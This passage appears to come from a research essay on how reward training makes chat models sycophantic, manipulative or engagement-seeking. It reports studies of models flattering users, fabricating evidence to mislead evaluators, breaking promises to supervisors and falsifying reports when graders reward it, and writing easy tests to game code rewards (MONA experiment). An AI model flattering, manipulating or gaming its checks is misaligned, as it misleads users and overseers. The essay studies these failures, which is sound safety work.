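*FIGS* also shows that fixing one problem can cause another. When the researchers told the models to put accuracy first, Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy failures fell from 64.4% to 7.4%, but its failures to acknowledge the user's feelings and choices rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. A prompt that asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth reduced sycophancy failures to 24.9% without that increase. The researchers had tuned this prompt to their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere.

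*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) tests how models respond to a user's growing parasocial attachment, which here means treating a chatbot as a person, bonding with it and depending on it. Claude Sonnet 4 plays the user for up to 12 turns. It starts with something ordinary, such as a homework question, and then escalates in one of these ways or all three, except in a control version with no escalation. Judges score each reply from 0, for keeping a boundary, to 3, for actively encouraging the attachment.

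The table gives average scores over all versions, including the control, for eight models that were free to use in April 2026.

| Model | Accepts being treated as a person | Encourages attachment | Encourages dependency | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
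| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Grok Fast (older version) | 0.83 | 1.14 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Models of different sizes from the same company score similarly, which suggests that training choices matter more than size. The control makes it possible to measure the effect of escalation. When the user escalated in all three ways, overall scores rose significantly for every model except the two Claude models. By the twelfth turn of these conversations, the Grok models and Gemini 3 Flash averaged above 1.5, while both Claude models stayed below 0.5.

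Claude Sonnet 4 was also the main judge, which could have biased the scores towards its own family. The second judge, GPT-5.2, ranked the models almost identically. But it hardly ever gave a 0, which reduced the gap between the highest and lowest scores from about sevenfold to 2.4-fold, and its scores showed a significant rise for only four models. Singh and colleagues therefore trust the ranking but not the size of the differences.

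*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests for manipulation directly, using 1,000 scenarios of four turns each. A judge scores each conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 tactics, for a maximum of 150. Four of the 13 models averaged above 30: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek V3.2. GPT-5.4 scored lower, although people rate it above three of those four in general comparisons. Fabricated facts and false claims of authority were most common in the middle turns, while emotional blackmail and attempts to create dependence came mainly near the end.

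These scores don't measure how often models manipulate people unprompted. The tested model gets a hidden goal, a description of the user's weaknesses and an order never to mention the goal. Several of the 15 tactics involve concealing one's aims, so a model that follows its instructions will score on them. The judge is also told to count very slight signs, such as one unnecessary sentence of empathy, if the model planned them in its private reasoning. Yue and colleagues found only a moderate correlation, 0.46, between the judge's scores and those of human annotators.

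### Whether the tests vary the user's vulnerability

None of the three tests isolates the effect of the user's vulnerability. *FIGS* varies the subject, the kind of error it tries to provoke, the stakes and how hard the user pushes. *CogManip* gives every user weaknesses but has no matching users without them. *CoMPASS* has four characters, including a student who lives alone and a recently widowed retiree, but they differ in age, job, style and circumstances. Except in the control version, all four also have the same instruction to act on a deep need for the chatbot. The choice of character made little difference to the scores.

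A model could therefore do well on all three and still treat vulnerable users worse than other users. A high score also wouldn't show that user feedback had caused the problem, because the tests compare finished models, not the same model before and after training on that feedback.

A direct test would keep the user's messages the same, change only the profile, as Williams and colleagues did with the two versions of Mateo, and compare how often the replies were harmful. The tester would need to know which detail to change, and it may not be an obvious one such as dependence on the chatbot. In one of their experiments, a liking for the colour red set off the harmful replies.

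## Sycophancy and harm under single-turn training

Williams and colleagues trained on ratings from simulated users, so their results don't show whether single-turn training teaches models anything that works on people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with paid human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used ordinary RLHF, with one score for each output and no later turns. Their models became more convincing without becoming more accurate.

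### More convincing, no more accurate

In the first task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the second, a model wrote a Python program to solve a hard problem. The researchers could check whether the answers and programs were correct. Several readers without a time limit had determined the right answer to each question, and a program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem, an average of 34 tests.

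For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on data from ChatbotArena, a website where users compare two chatbots' replies to their own prompts. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they imitated how people check code. Evaluators in a pilot typically wrote two or three simple tests, so a program received a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise.

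Thirty-five people hired through Upwork, a freelancing site, then judged the answers, and ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs. They had three minutes for each answer and ten minutes for each program, and earned more for correct judgements. They didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs they accepted |
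|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, ChatbotArena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy hardly changed. In the first row, the evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time, which is worse than chance. They were trying just as hard, since they used the full three minutes for each answer and spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF.

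The trained model invented more plausible evidence, including statistics, and argued consistently for wrong answers, whereas the original model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. Its programs were also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58.3%, but its mistake was easy to find.

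When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the models became more accurate and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. Training was single-turn in both cases, so the difference came from what the reward measured.

The experiment shows that single-turn training can teach a model to mislead people, but it doesn't test sycophancy, because the evaluators had no personal stake in the answers and no opinions for the model to agree with. The models were also small, with about 7 billion parameters, and the evaluators were short of time.

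### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a released model came from an update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI rolled out in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI said the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

OpenAI combines several reward signals in training, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

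A new signal doesn't need much weight to have this effect. Suppose that the reward is

(1 − w) · main score + w · thumbs score

and that the honest reply to the nervous presenter has a main score of 0.7 and a thumbs score of 0.5, while the flattering reply has 0.6 and 0.9. At w = 0.2, both replies total 0.66. With any more weight on thumbs, training favours flattery, although the main score still favours honesty. OpenAI didn't give the real weights. Han and colleagues saw a similar trade-off at Meta, where more weight on predicted hearts brought more hearts and less helpful replies.

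The thumbs signal may not have been the only cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally. It called its explanation an early assessment and didn't report retraining the model without the thumbs signal to test this.

OpenAI's standard evaluations before release looked good, but none of those it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares the results, people seemed to like it. Such tests look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, among other things, so this one partly repeated the training signal and was unlikely to expose that signal's faults. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some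 worried about its tone. OpenAI released the model anyway because of the users' response, and later called that the wrong decision.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday, which took about a day. It later said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, and give more weight to testers' impressions even when the metrics look good. It also planned an optional early trial for some updates and promised to announce even subtle changes, along with their known limitations.

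OpenAI doesn't state the horizon in either of its two accounts of the episode. In one, it describes giving the model a prompt, rating its responses and making the higher-rated ones more likely. That sounds like single-turn training, but it would also fit Jiang and colleagues' method, which has a much longer horizon. OpenAI also doesn't say whether a thumbs-up counted only towards the reply it was attached to. The episode fits the view that single-turn training can produce sycophancy, but it isn't a confirmed case.

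The other account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI promises to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", but doesn't explain how it would measure this, or whether the measure would be part of the reward or only inform release decisions. Measuring satisfaction over a longer period should help with flattery that users come to resent, as it should with clickbait that disillusions its readers.

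### What agreeable advice does to people

OpenAI didn't report how the sycophantic replies affected users. Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured such effects in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026).

Cheng and colleagues first tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others. On average, the models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. The researchers also collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had voted that each poster was in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions, which included lying and forging a signature.

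The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being at fault in a quarrel and read a single reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a model for eight turns. The model either endorsed what the participant had done or disapproved of it. The table compares people who received endorsement with people who received disapproval.

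| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to apologise or make amends |
|---|---|---|
| One reply, varying how human the style was | +62% | −28% |
| One reply, presented as from an AI or a person | +43% | −21% |
| Eight turns about a real conflict | +25% | −10% |

Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the quarrel. They apologised or admitted fault in 75% of the letters written after a disapproving reply, compared with 50% after an endorsing one. Yet people rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the model more and were 13% more willing to use it again. Making the replies warmer or labelling them as AI-written did not change the effect on participants' judgement.

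The experiments with one reply are the most relevant to single-turn training. The reply made people surer that they were right, and the same people then rated it more highly. Training on such ratings would therefore reinforce the reply even if the reward covered only one turn.

These were ordinary participants, and the effects held after the researchers accounted for personality, demographics and experience with AI. Williams and colleagues' model had to identify the 2% of users who rewarded harmful encouragement. If most people prefer endorsement, a model can learn to endorse everyone, which is easier than identifying a small group of users but also easier for a developer to notice.

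The size of the effects is less certain. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, because participants often took supposedly neutral replies as approval, so some of the difference may come from disapproval making people more apologetic. The main results also measure what people said they would do, not whether they later apologised. The researchers compared finished models without knowing how many turns the reward covered in each one's training, so the study shows what a reward based on users' ratings would favour, not how these 11 models became sycophantic.

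### How users rated disempowering conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful influence on users by having Claude Opus 4.5 classify 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. The classification covered three risks: that the user would come to believe something false, adopt a moral judgement that wasn't really their own, or act against their own values. They call this disempowerment "potential" because a transcript seldom shows what happened afterwards.

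Severe cases were rare. Anthropic puts them at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for moral judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. All three risks were more common when the user seemed vulnerable, and about 1 conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability.

Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of harm had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

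The pattern changed when the transcript showed signs that harm had occurred. Some users sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, then came back and wrote things like "it wasn't me". Ratings were well below average in conversations with harmful actions or borrowed moral judgements. But users who had adopted false beliefs still gave more thumbs-up than average, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

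Each rating in this analysis covers a whole conversation, so it doesn't show which reply the user liked. It also doesn't show how the same user would have rated a more cautious answer. People who choose to rate a conversation may differ from those who don't. The ratings give reason to worry about training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, but they don't measure what such training would do.

Sharma and colleagues came closer to that by testing a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 conversations ending in a message that invited a disempowering reply, such as a request for a moral verdict. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 32 replies to each, and the reward model picked the best from increasingly large subsets. If it scored disempowering replies higher than others, their share among the winners should have risen as the subsets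 grew, but the share changed little.

This suggests that a single-turn reward doesn't necessarily push a model towards such replies, at least when it isn't based on raw user ratings. But this one didn't push the model away from them either. The researchers' grader was noisy and the conversations were artificial, so they could have missed a modest preference in either direction.

### How a bot that only agrees can create false certainty

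In most of the conversations where Sharma and colleagues found a risk of false beliefs, the problem grew as the conversation went on. Users looked for confirmation, Claude gave it, and the users built on it. In one group of conversations, which often lasted more than 30 exchanges, Claude treated coincidences and technical glitches as proof that someone was persecuting the user. Anthropic says its safeguards mostly work on individual exchanges and may miss patterns like this.

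A chatbot can take part in such a spiral without aiming for it. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, demonstrate this with a mathematical model of a perfectly rational user. She wants to know whether vaccines are safe. In the model they are, but she starts out giving each possibility a 50% chance. Each round of conversation then has four steps:

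1. The user states an opinion. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so with a probability of 70%.
2. The bot looks up two findings. Because vaccines are safe, each finding has a 60% chance of pointing towards safety and a 40% chance of pointing towards danger.
3. The bot reports one finding. An impartial bot picks one at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic bot reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just stated, and may make it up.
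4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, assuming that the bot is impartial.

A parameter π sets how often the bot is sycophantic, from never (0) to always (1). Chandra and colleagues cite earlier tests that put current models at roughly 0.5 to 0.7.

Each report of danger multiplies the user's odds that vaccines are dangerous by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each report of safety divides them by 1.5. Starting from even odds, she becomes 99% sure of the false claim once she has heard 12 more reports of danger than of safety. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic delusional spiral.

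The spiral occurs because what she says affects what she hears. After one report of danger, she is 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous, so she is more likely to say so in the next round and hear it confirmed. After three such reports in a row, she is 77% sure.

The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of 11 values of π. With an impartial bot, catastrophic spirals were very rare. They became significantly more common even at π = 0.1, and at π = 1 they happened in half of the conversations. A bot that made up findings at random, regardless of the user's opinion, caused fewer spirals at every value of π above 0.

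Chandra and colleagues then tried two remedies. In the first, the bot could report only true findings, though it could still choose which ones. In the second, the user knew that the bot might be sycophantic and used its replies to estimate how often it was.

| Bot | User | Where spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial bot |
|---|---|---|
| Can make up findings | Trusts the bot | π of 0.1 and above |
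| Reports only true findings | Trusts the bot | π of 0.1 and above |
| Can make up findings | Knows it may be sycophantic | π from 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Reports only true findings | Knows it may be sycophantic | π of 0.2 and above |

Both remedies made spirals less common, but neither eliminated them. The truthful bot still misleads the user because it can choose between two findings. When she says that vaccines are dangerous, at least one finding supports her 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²), whereas a randomly chosen one would support her only 40% of the time. If the bot agrees whenever it can, then once she is more than about 71% sure of the false claim, its next report is more likely to strengthen her belief than weaken it.

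The informed user did best against a bot that flattered her constantly, because she noticed and stopped trusting it. She found it harder to detect a bot that told her selected truths than one that made things up. Chandra and colleagues mention an accountant who began using a chatbot for office work and within weeks came to believe he was trapped in a false universe. He eventually suspected the chatbot of sycophancy, but continued to spiral into delusion.

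The model shows that agreement is enough to cause a spiral, but not how often this happens in real life. The simulated user hears only from the chatbot and keeps talking for 100 rounds. A real person might ask a doctor or a friend, or get bored and stop. On the other hand, real people don't reason as well as the simulated user does.

### Planning a spiral and producing one

Single-turn training doesn't reward a model for planning a spiral, for example by raising a fear that the user doesn't yet have and accepting a lower rating now to get higher ones later. The bot in Chandra and colleagues' model doesn't plan beyond the current round, and it supports a true belief as readily as a false one.

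Single-turn training can still produce a spiral in which the user grows more certain as the model keeps agreeing. If agreeing scores higher than a gentle challenge at every turn, training favours agreement throughout the conversation, whatever the user has come to believe. The user's growing certainty doesn't lower the score, so the reward doesn't discourage the model from reinforcing it.

The behavior Anthropic found in real conversations looks more like this habit than a plan. Users typically asked for verdicts and scripts, and Claude went along instead of pushing users in a direction of its own. Transcripts alone can't rule out planning, but they give little reason to assume it.

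Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, blame spirals of this kind on training for immediate approval. They argue that rewarding each turn favours staying agreeable and keeping the conversation going. It does favour agreeableness if raters prefer agreement. But single-turn training gives no credit for getting another message from the user, so it favours longer conversations only if raters also like replies that invite one.

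Anderson and colleagues want developers to offer at least one optional mode trained for long-term well-being, using signals such as whether people later regret what they did. They acknowledge that such outcomes arrive late and are hard to observe or trace to a particular reply. A longer horizon could discourage replies that users come to regret, but Sharma and colleagues' ratings suggest that it may not help with false beliefs, because users who had adopted them stayed satisfied.

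## How single-turn training can still reward effects on later turns

A developer can set the horizon to one in the training code and still produce a model that has some habits because of their effects on later turns. A reward based on the user's next message explicitly includes one such effect. Others influence the model through factors not specified in the code, such as where the conversations come from, which version the company releases, what the raters had in mind and what the model learned before this training began.

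### Retraining on conversations the model has shaped

The prompts in single-turn training are a fixed dataset within one run, but they can change when a company retrains its model. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* describes plans for a "data fly-wheel", in which Chai would use its latest conversations to train the chatbot and the reward model in turn. The people in those conversations have already used an earlier version of the chatbot, which may have changed what they like.

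In the original example of the nervous presenter, the honest reply scored 0.7 and the flattering one 0.6, and after single-turn training the model flattered about 27% of the time. Suppose users get used to praise over some months, and the honest reply's score falls to 0.55. A successor trained from the same starting model, with the same penalty, would flatter about 62% of the time. Users' expectations changed between the two runs, so neither run gave any reply credit for changing them.

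This is drift, and it could also have made the successor more honest if frank replies had taught users to value frankness. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) use "auto-induced distributional shift" for any case where an algorithm changes the distribution of its own inputs. They don't consider this bad in itself, since a good collision alarm also changes its own data by preventing crashes. They worry about a system that learns to cause such changes because they improve its score.

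There is little direct evidence about this drift in chat models. Williams and colleagues retrained their models repeatedly on the models' own conversations, but each round used new simulated users, so no user could carry changed tastes from one round to the next.

### An outer loop that picks winners

Krueger and colleagues say that an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance, and hidden if the learner acts as though the incentive weren't there. Single-turn training is a way of hiding the incentive to influence later turns. To test how well such hiding works, Krueger and colleagues had a learner play a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. The table shows the learner's reward in each round.

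| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by 1, so always defecting earns −0.5 per round and always cooperating earns 0. Cooperation is the unwanted behaviour in this test because it gives up reward now to create a better situation later. Flattery has the same structure when it scores slightly less at first but puts the presenter in a generous mood.

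A learner with a discount factor of 0 should defect, and ordinary learners almost always did. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. Large populations often ended up cooperating, even though each learner still had a discount factor of 0. A learner that happens to cooperate repeatedly gets the better situation, so it has the higher reward when the outer loop compares learners, and the loop copies its parameters. The loop therefore rewards the effect of cooperating on later situations, which is not part of the learner's own gradient.

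One of their learners failed even without an outer loop. It used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each move's reward, again with a discount factor of 0. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. Because it usually repeated its last move, its estimates gave too much weight to cooperating after cooperating, which earns 0, and defecting after defecting, which earns −0.5.

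Something similar could happen with thumbs-up ratings if flattering replies mostly go to users who are already in a good mood from earlier flattery. Comparing several replies to the same prompt, as GRPO does, avoids this problem because every reply is to the same user in the same state.

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender, in which seeing an article increases a user's interest in similar ones and users who dislike what they see visit less. These shifts happened even under ordinary training, because the researchers had built them into the simulation. Interests changed faster and further when an outer loop selected for accurate predictions of clicks. Among recommenders with equal accuracy, the outer loop caused more change than ordinary training only above 60% accuracy, so less accurate recommenders seem not to have exploited the effect.

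The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through different copies of the environment, so that a learner doesn't stay in the copy where its earlier actions would raise its later rewards. It mostly worked in the simple tests but not in the recommender.

These experiments show that a myopic learning rule can produce a result that isn't myopic. But the policy in the prisoner's dilemma had a single parameter and the recommender was a very small network, so we can't infer how large the effect would be in a chat model.

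### Keeping the version that brings people back

Companies run a slower outer loop of their own when they test several versions on users and keep the best. One common measure is retention. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), which compares chat models this way, defines it as

R(k) = users who come back k days after joining / users who joined

If a company keeps the version with the highest R(30), it selects for effects that take a month to appear, whatever horizon it used in training. A retention test also does the opposite of context swapping. Chai's researchers point out that the same users have to stay with the same chatbot throughout the test, so each version benefits from its own earlier effects on its users.

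Chai's tests show how much the choice of measure matters. The chatbot wrote four candidate replies to each message, and a reward model chose which one the user saw. The researchers tested three reward models for 30 days, each on a separate group of new users. The table shows the change relative to a chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention on day 30 |
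|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

A company would keep the first version if it wanted long conversations, or the third if it wanted retention. All three versions scored replies one at a time, and the experiment never updated the chatbot's parameters. The gains may be harmless, since people return to things they enjoy, but Chai didn't test whether coming back was good for them.

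*What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (OpenAI, 2025) says that the company also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports, citing four employees, that users in live tests were more likely to return daily to the sycophantic version of GPT-4o than to rival versions. So the best-documented case of sycophancy in a released model involved both selection for return visits and training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and nobody has published a way to separate the two.

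Selection of this kind is much weaker than training, because a company compares only a handful of versions while training compares millions of replies. Suppose five versions differ at random in retention, which has a correlation of 0.3 with how dependent a version makes its users. The winner will be about 1.16 standard deviations above average in retention, but only about 0.35 in dependence. One such choice has little effect on dependence, but a long series of releases, each built on the last winner, could have a much larger one.

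Developers can also find features to reward by comparing models with different user retention. *Unveiling the Secrets of Engaging Conversations* (2024) compared role-playing models in live tests, counting one as better than another only if its retention was higher on at least six of seven days. This produced 53 pairs of models in a month. The researchers then looked for features of the dialogue that consistently separated the better models from the worse ones. If a developer adds such a feature to the reward, single-turn training will directly reinforce replies with a feature linked to higher retention.

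### Ratings that contain a forecast

A reward model trained on single replies can also learn about effects on later turns, because the people who rate the replies may take those effects into account. The standard formula assumes that a rater compares only the immediate rewards of two replies. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, argue that people often judge a choice by what is likely to follow from it. In their example, two routes through a grid are equally long, but one ends nearer the goal. Most people would prefer that route, although both have earned the same reward so far.

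They model such a judgement with the optimal advantage:

A*(x, y) = Q*(x, y) − V*(x)

Q*(x, y) is the expected total reward from giving reply y in context x and then continuing as well as possible. V*(x) is the expected total when the first reply is also the best one. The advantage, A*(x, y) = Q*(x, y) − V*(x), is therefore 0 for the best reply and negative for every worse one. The chance that a rater prefers y to y′ is σ(A*(x, y) − A*(x, y′)), where σ is the logistic function.

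With the presenter's original scores, flattery scores 1.5 over two turns and honesty scores 1.2, so their advantages are 0 and −0.3. A rater who considered only the immediate scores would prefer flattery about 48% of the time. A rater who foresaw both turns and cared only about their scores would prefer it about 57% of the time. A reward model fitted to this second rater's choices would score flattery higher, and single-turn training would then favour it.

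Knox and colleagues prove that if the learned advantages are exact, choosing the highest-scoring action at every step is optimal for the whole task. The best action always has an advantage of 0, so a policy can never gain later by accepting a lower score now. They suggest this may happen in chat models such as ChatGPT and Llama 2, whose developers use a discount factor of 0 for a multi-turn task without explaining why. Jiang and colleagues' method, described earlier, deliberately builds a similar forecast of later turns into the score.

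The evidence that real raters do this is moderate. An earlier study by Knox and others found that the advantage model fitted a set of human preferences better than the standard model did. The 2024 experiments used artificial preferences in small grid worlds, and the application to chat models reinterprets existing methods without testing what their raters were thinking. Knox and colleagues also say the model doesn't describe all human preferences. Raters who read one reply in a few minutes can hardly work out the best possible continuation of a conversation.

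When raters score a reply by predicting its later effects, their standards determine which effects are rewarded. A rater who expects the presenter's talk to run over time will score a flattering reply lower, and one who sees the point of a clarifying question will score it higher. Rewarding predicted effects therefore seems more likely to encourage help than manipulation, and some proposals deliberately rely on raters to judge a reply by its expected consequences. It would become dangerous if raters were instructed to prefer replies that keep people using the product.

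### Aims the model brings with it

A model may also pursue long-term aims that its single-turn training didn't reward, since this training doesn't remove what the model learned from its pretraining text. *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, an online essay, gives the example of a model that learns to predict people who seek power and therefore produces text aimed at gaining power for them.

Single-turn training can strengthen such a habit by accident. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained a simple policy with GRPO on a reward that depended only on the quality of an action. A separate trait that did not affect the reward became more common when it correlated positively with quality and less common when it correlated negatively. The trait couldn't become more common if no available action had it.

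When the two replies were otherwise equally good, training did not change how often the chatbot suggested that the presenter check with it before talking to colleagues. But suppose warm replies score 0.8 and cool ones 0.6, and the suggestion appears in 60% of warm replies and 20% of cool ones. If the starting model is warm half the time, 40% of its replies contain the suggestion. With the same penalty as before, training raises the share of warm replies to about 88%, which raises the share containing the suggestion to about 55%. This increase may make users more dependent on the chatbot, although no reward depended on that effect.

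More worryingly, training might teach a model to aim at the reward itself. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents, teaching one copy that the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and teaching the other the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task they could finish only by using a tool they had to promise a supervisor not to use.

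The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The early version did so 40% and 24% of the time. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed the same pattern. In 14 coding tests, later versions also followed the grader's supposed preferences on details such as quotation marks more closely, but their responses to conflicts between other authorities changed comparatively little.

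This is fairly strong evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to what it thinks its grader wants, but it is much weaker evidence about chat. The tests were mostly short programming tasks, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. They suggest that a model might reason about graders in coding tasks but rely on rules of thumb about user satisfaction in ordinary conversation.

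The study also doesn't show that the aim is long-term. Its method can't distinguish a myopic model, which optimizes for a high score on its current reply, from one that pleases the grader to protect a later goal. Neither result shows a model cultivating a user over several turns.

### What a developer would have to disclose

A statement that training used one reply at a time rules out very little of this. To judge whether training was single-turn in effect, an outsider would need to know:

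- which rewards counted towards each reply, and what any reward model had learned to predict;
- how long after the reply the developer collected the ratings or other signals;
- whether raters had instructions to consider a reply's consequences, and for whom;
- whether the training conversations came from users of earlier versions, and whether the same people appeared in successive rounds;
- how many versions the developer compared in live tests, for how long, and which measures decided the winner;
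- what other reinforcement learning the model had been through, and over what horizons.

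## Judging replies by foresight or by hindsight

A rater can score a reply before or after its consequences are known, and two research teams disagree about which is safer. Farquhar and colleagues want an overseer to forecast how useful a reply will be, without seeing what happens next. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, want evaluators to see the consequences, or a simulation of them, before rating the reply.

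### One step and a forecast

MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Training has a horizon of one step, which could make a model bad at long tasks, so an overseer adds a score for how much each step seems likely to help with the rest of the task. The policy maximises

r_MONA(s, a) = r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

In a chat, s would be the conversation so far and a would be the reply. The immediate reward is r_I, and the overseer's approval is r_A. Approval can come from a person, a reward model, a set of written principles or even a long research project, but it mustn't depend on what actually happened after the step.

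The example of the nervous presenter shows why that condition matters. The honest reply scored 0.7 and the flattering one 0.6. If an overseer expects flattery to lead to an overlong talk, it might give flattery an approval of 0.1 and honesty 0.4. Adding approval to each reply's score gives totals of 0.7 for flattery and 1.1 for honesty, so the gradient for flattery is 0.25 × (0.7 − 1.1) = −0.1. If the overseer instead waits for the presenter's next turn and uses its score as the approval, flattery gets 0.9 and honesty 0.5. The totals become 1.5 and 1.2, and the gradient is +0.075, the same as in two-turn training.

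Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a model gets a high reward through a plan that the developer wouldn't want and that needs at least two steps to work. They worry that overseers won't always recognise such plans. When the Go program AlphaGo played "Move 37" against Lee Sedol, top players thought it was a blunder and only later understood that it was brilliant. A baffling move is harmless in Go because the rules define winning perfectly. If the reward is flawed, a baffling plan could be brilliant or harmful, and the overseer may be unable to tell which. MONA gives up both kinds of plan, because a step earns no approval for benefits the overseer can't foresee.

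### What the theorem covers

Theorem 3.1 in the same paper compares the control incentives created by ordinary reinforcement learning and by MONA. Training creates a control incentive over something if the action can affect it and it can affect the reward that training maximises. Ordinary reinforcement learning creates control incentives over the current situation and reward and all later situations and rewards. Under MONA, they cover only the current situation, the immediate reward and the approval, because training no longer counts later rewards when it maximises reward for an action, even though the action still influences later situations and rewards.

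MONA could still reward a reply simply for winning a human rater's approval. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the model has an incentive to make the rater believe that an action will turn out well. MONA therefore can't stop sycophancy, which takes only one step.

The theorem also describes only incentives, not behaviour, so a model can still find a multi-step hack by chance if the first step scores well by itself. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than training that actively searches for such hacks. Their view seems reasonable, although they can't prove it.

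### Writing tests that are easy to pass

In the main experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash solves Python problems in two steps. It first writes ten tests for a problem and then writes a program that has to pass them.

Another language model scores the tests. A test gets 1 point if its input is valid and its expected output is correct, 0.3 if only one of these is true, and 0 otherwise. This score doesn't measure how well the tests cover the problem. The program's score is the share of the model's own tests that it passes, minus 0.002 for each character of code. The test-writing score counts a tenth as much as the program's score.

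Easy tests therefore don't lower the score in the first step, and they raise it in the second. Both methods use the same scores, but ordinary reinforcement learning gives the test-writing step credit for the program's score, while MONA gives it only the score for the tests. The researchers trained ten models with each method on 649 problems and kept 500 others for evaluation. They also told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was already so good at these problems that it had little left to learn.

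Both methods improved the programs over the first 300 to 400 training steps, but the models' tests already differed. One problem was to write a function that capitalises the first and last letter of each word. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning tested it only on single words and an empty string, while the MONA model also tested it on whole sentences.

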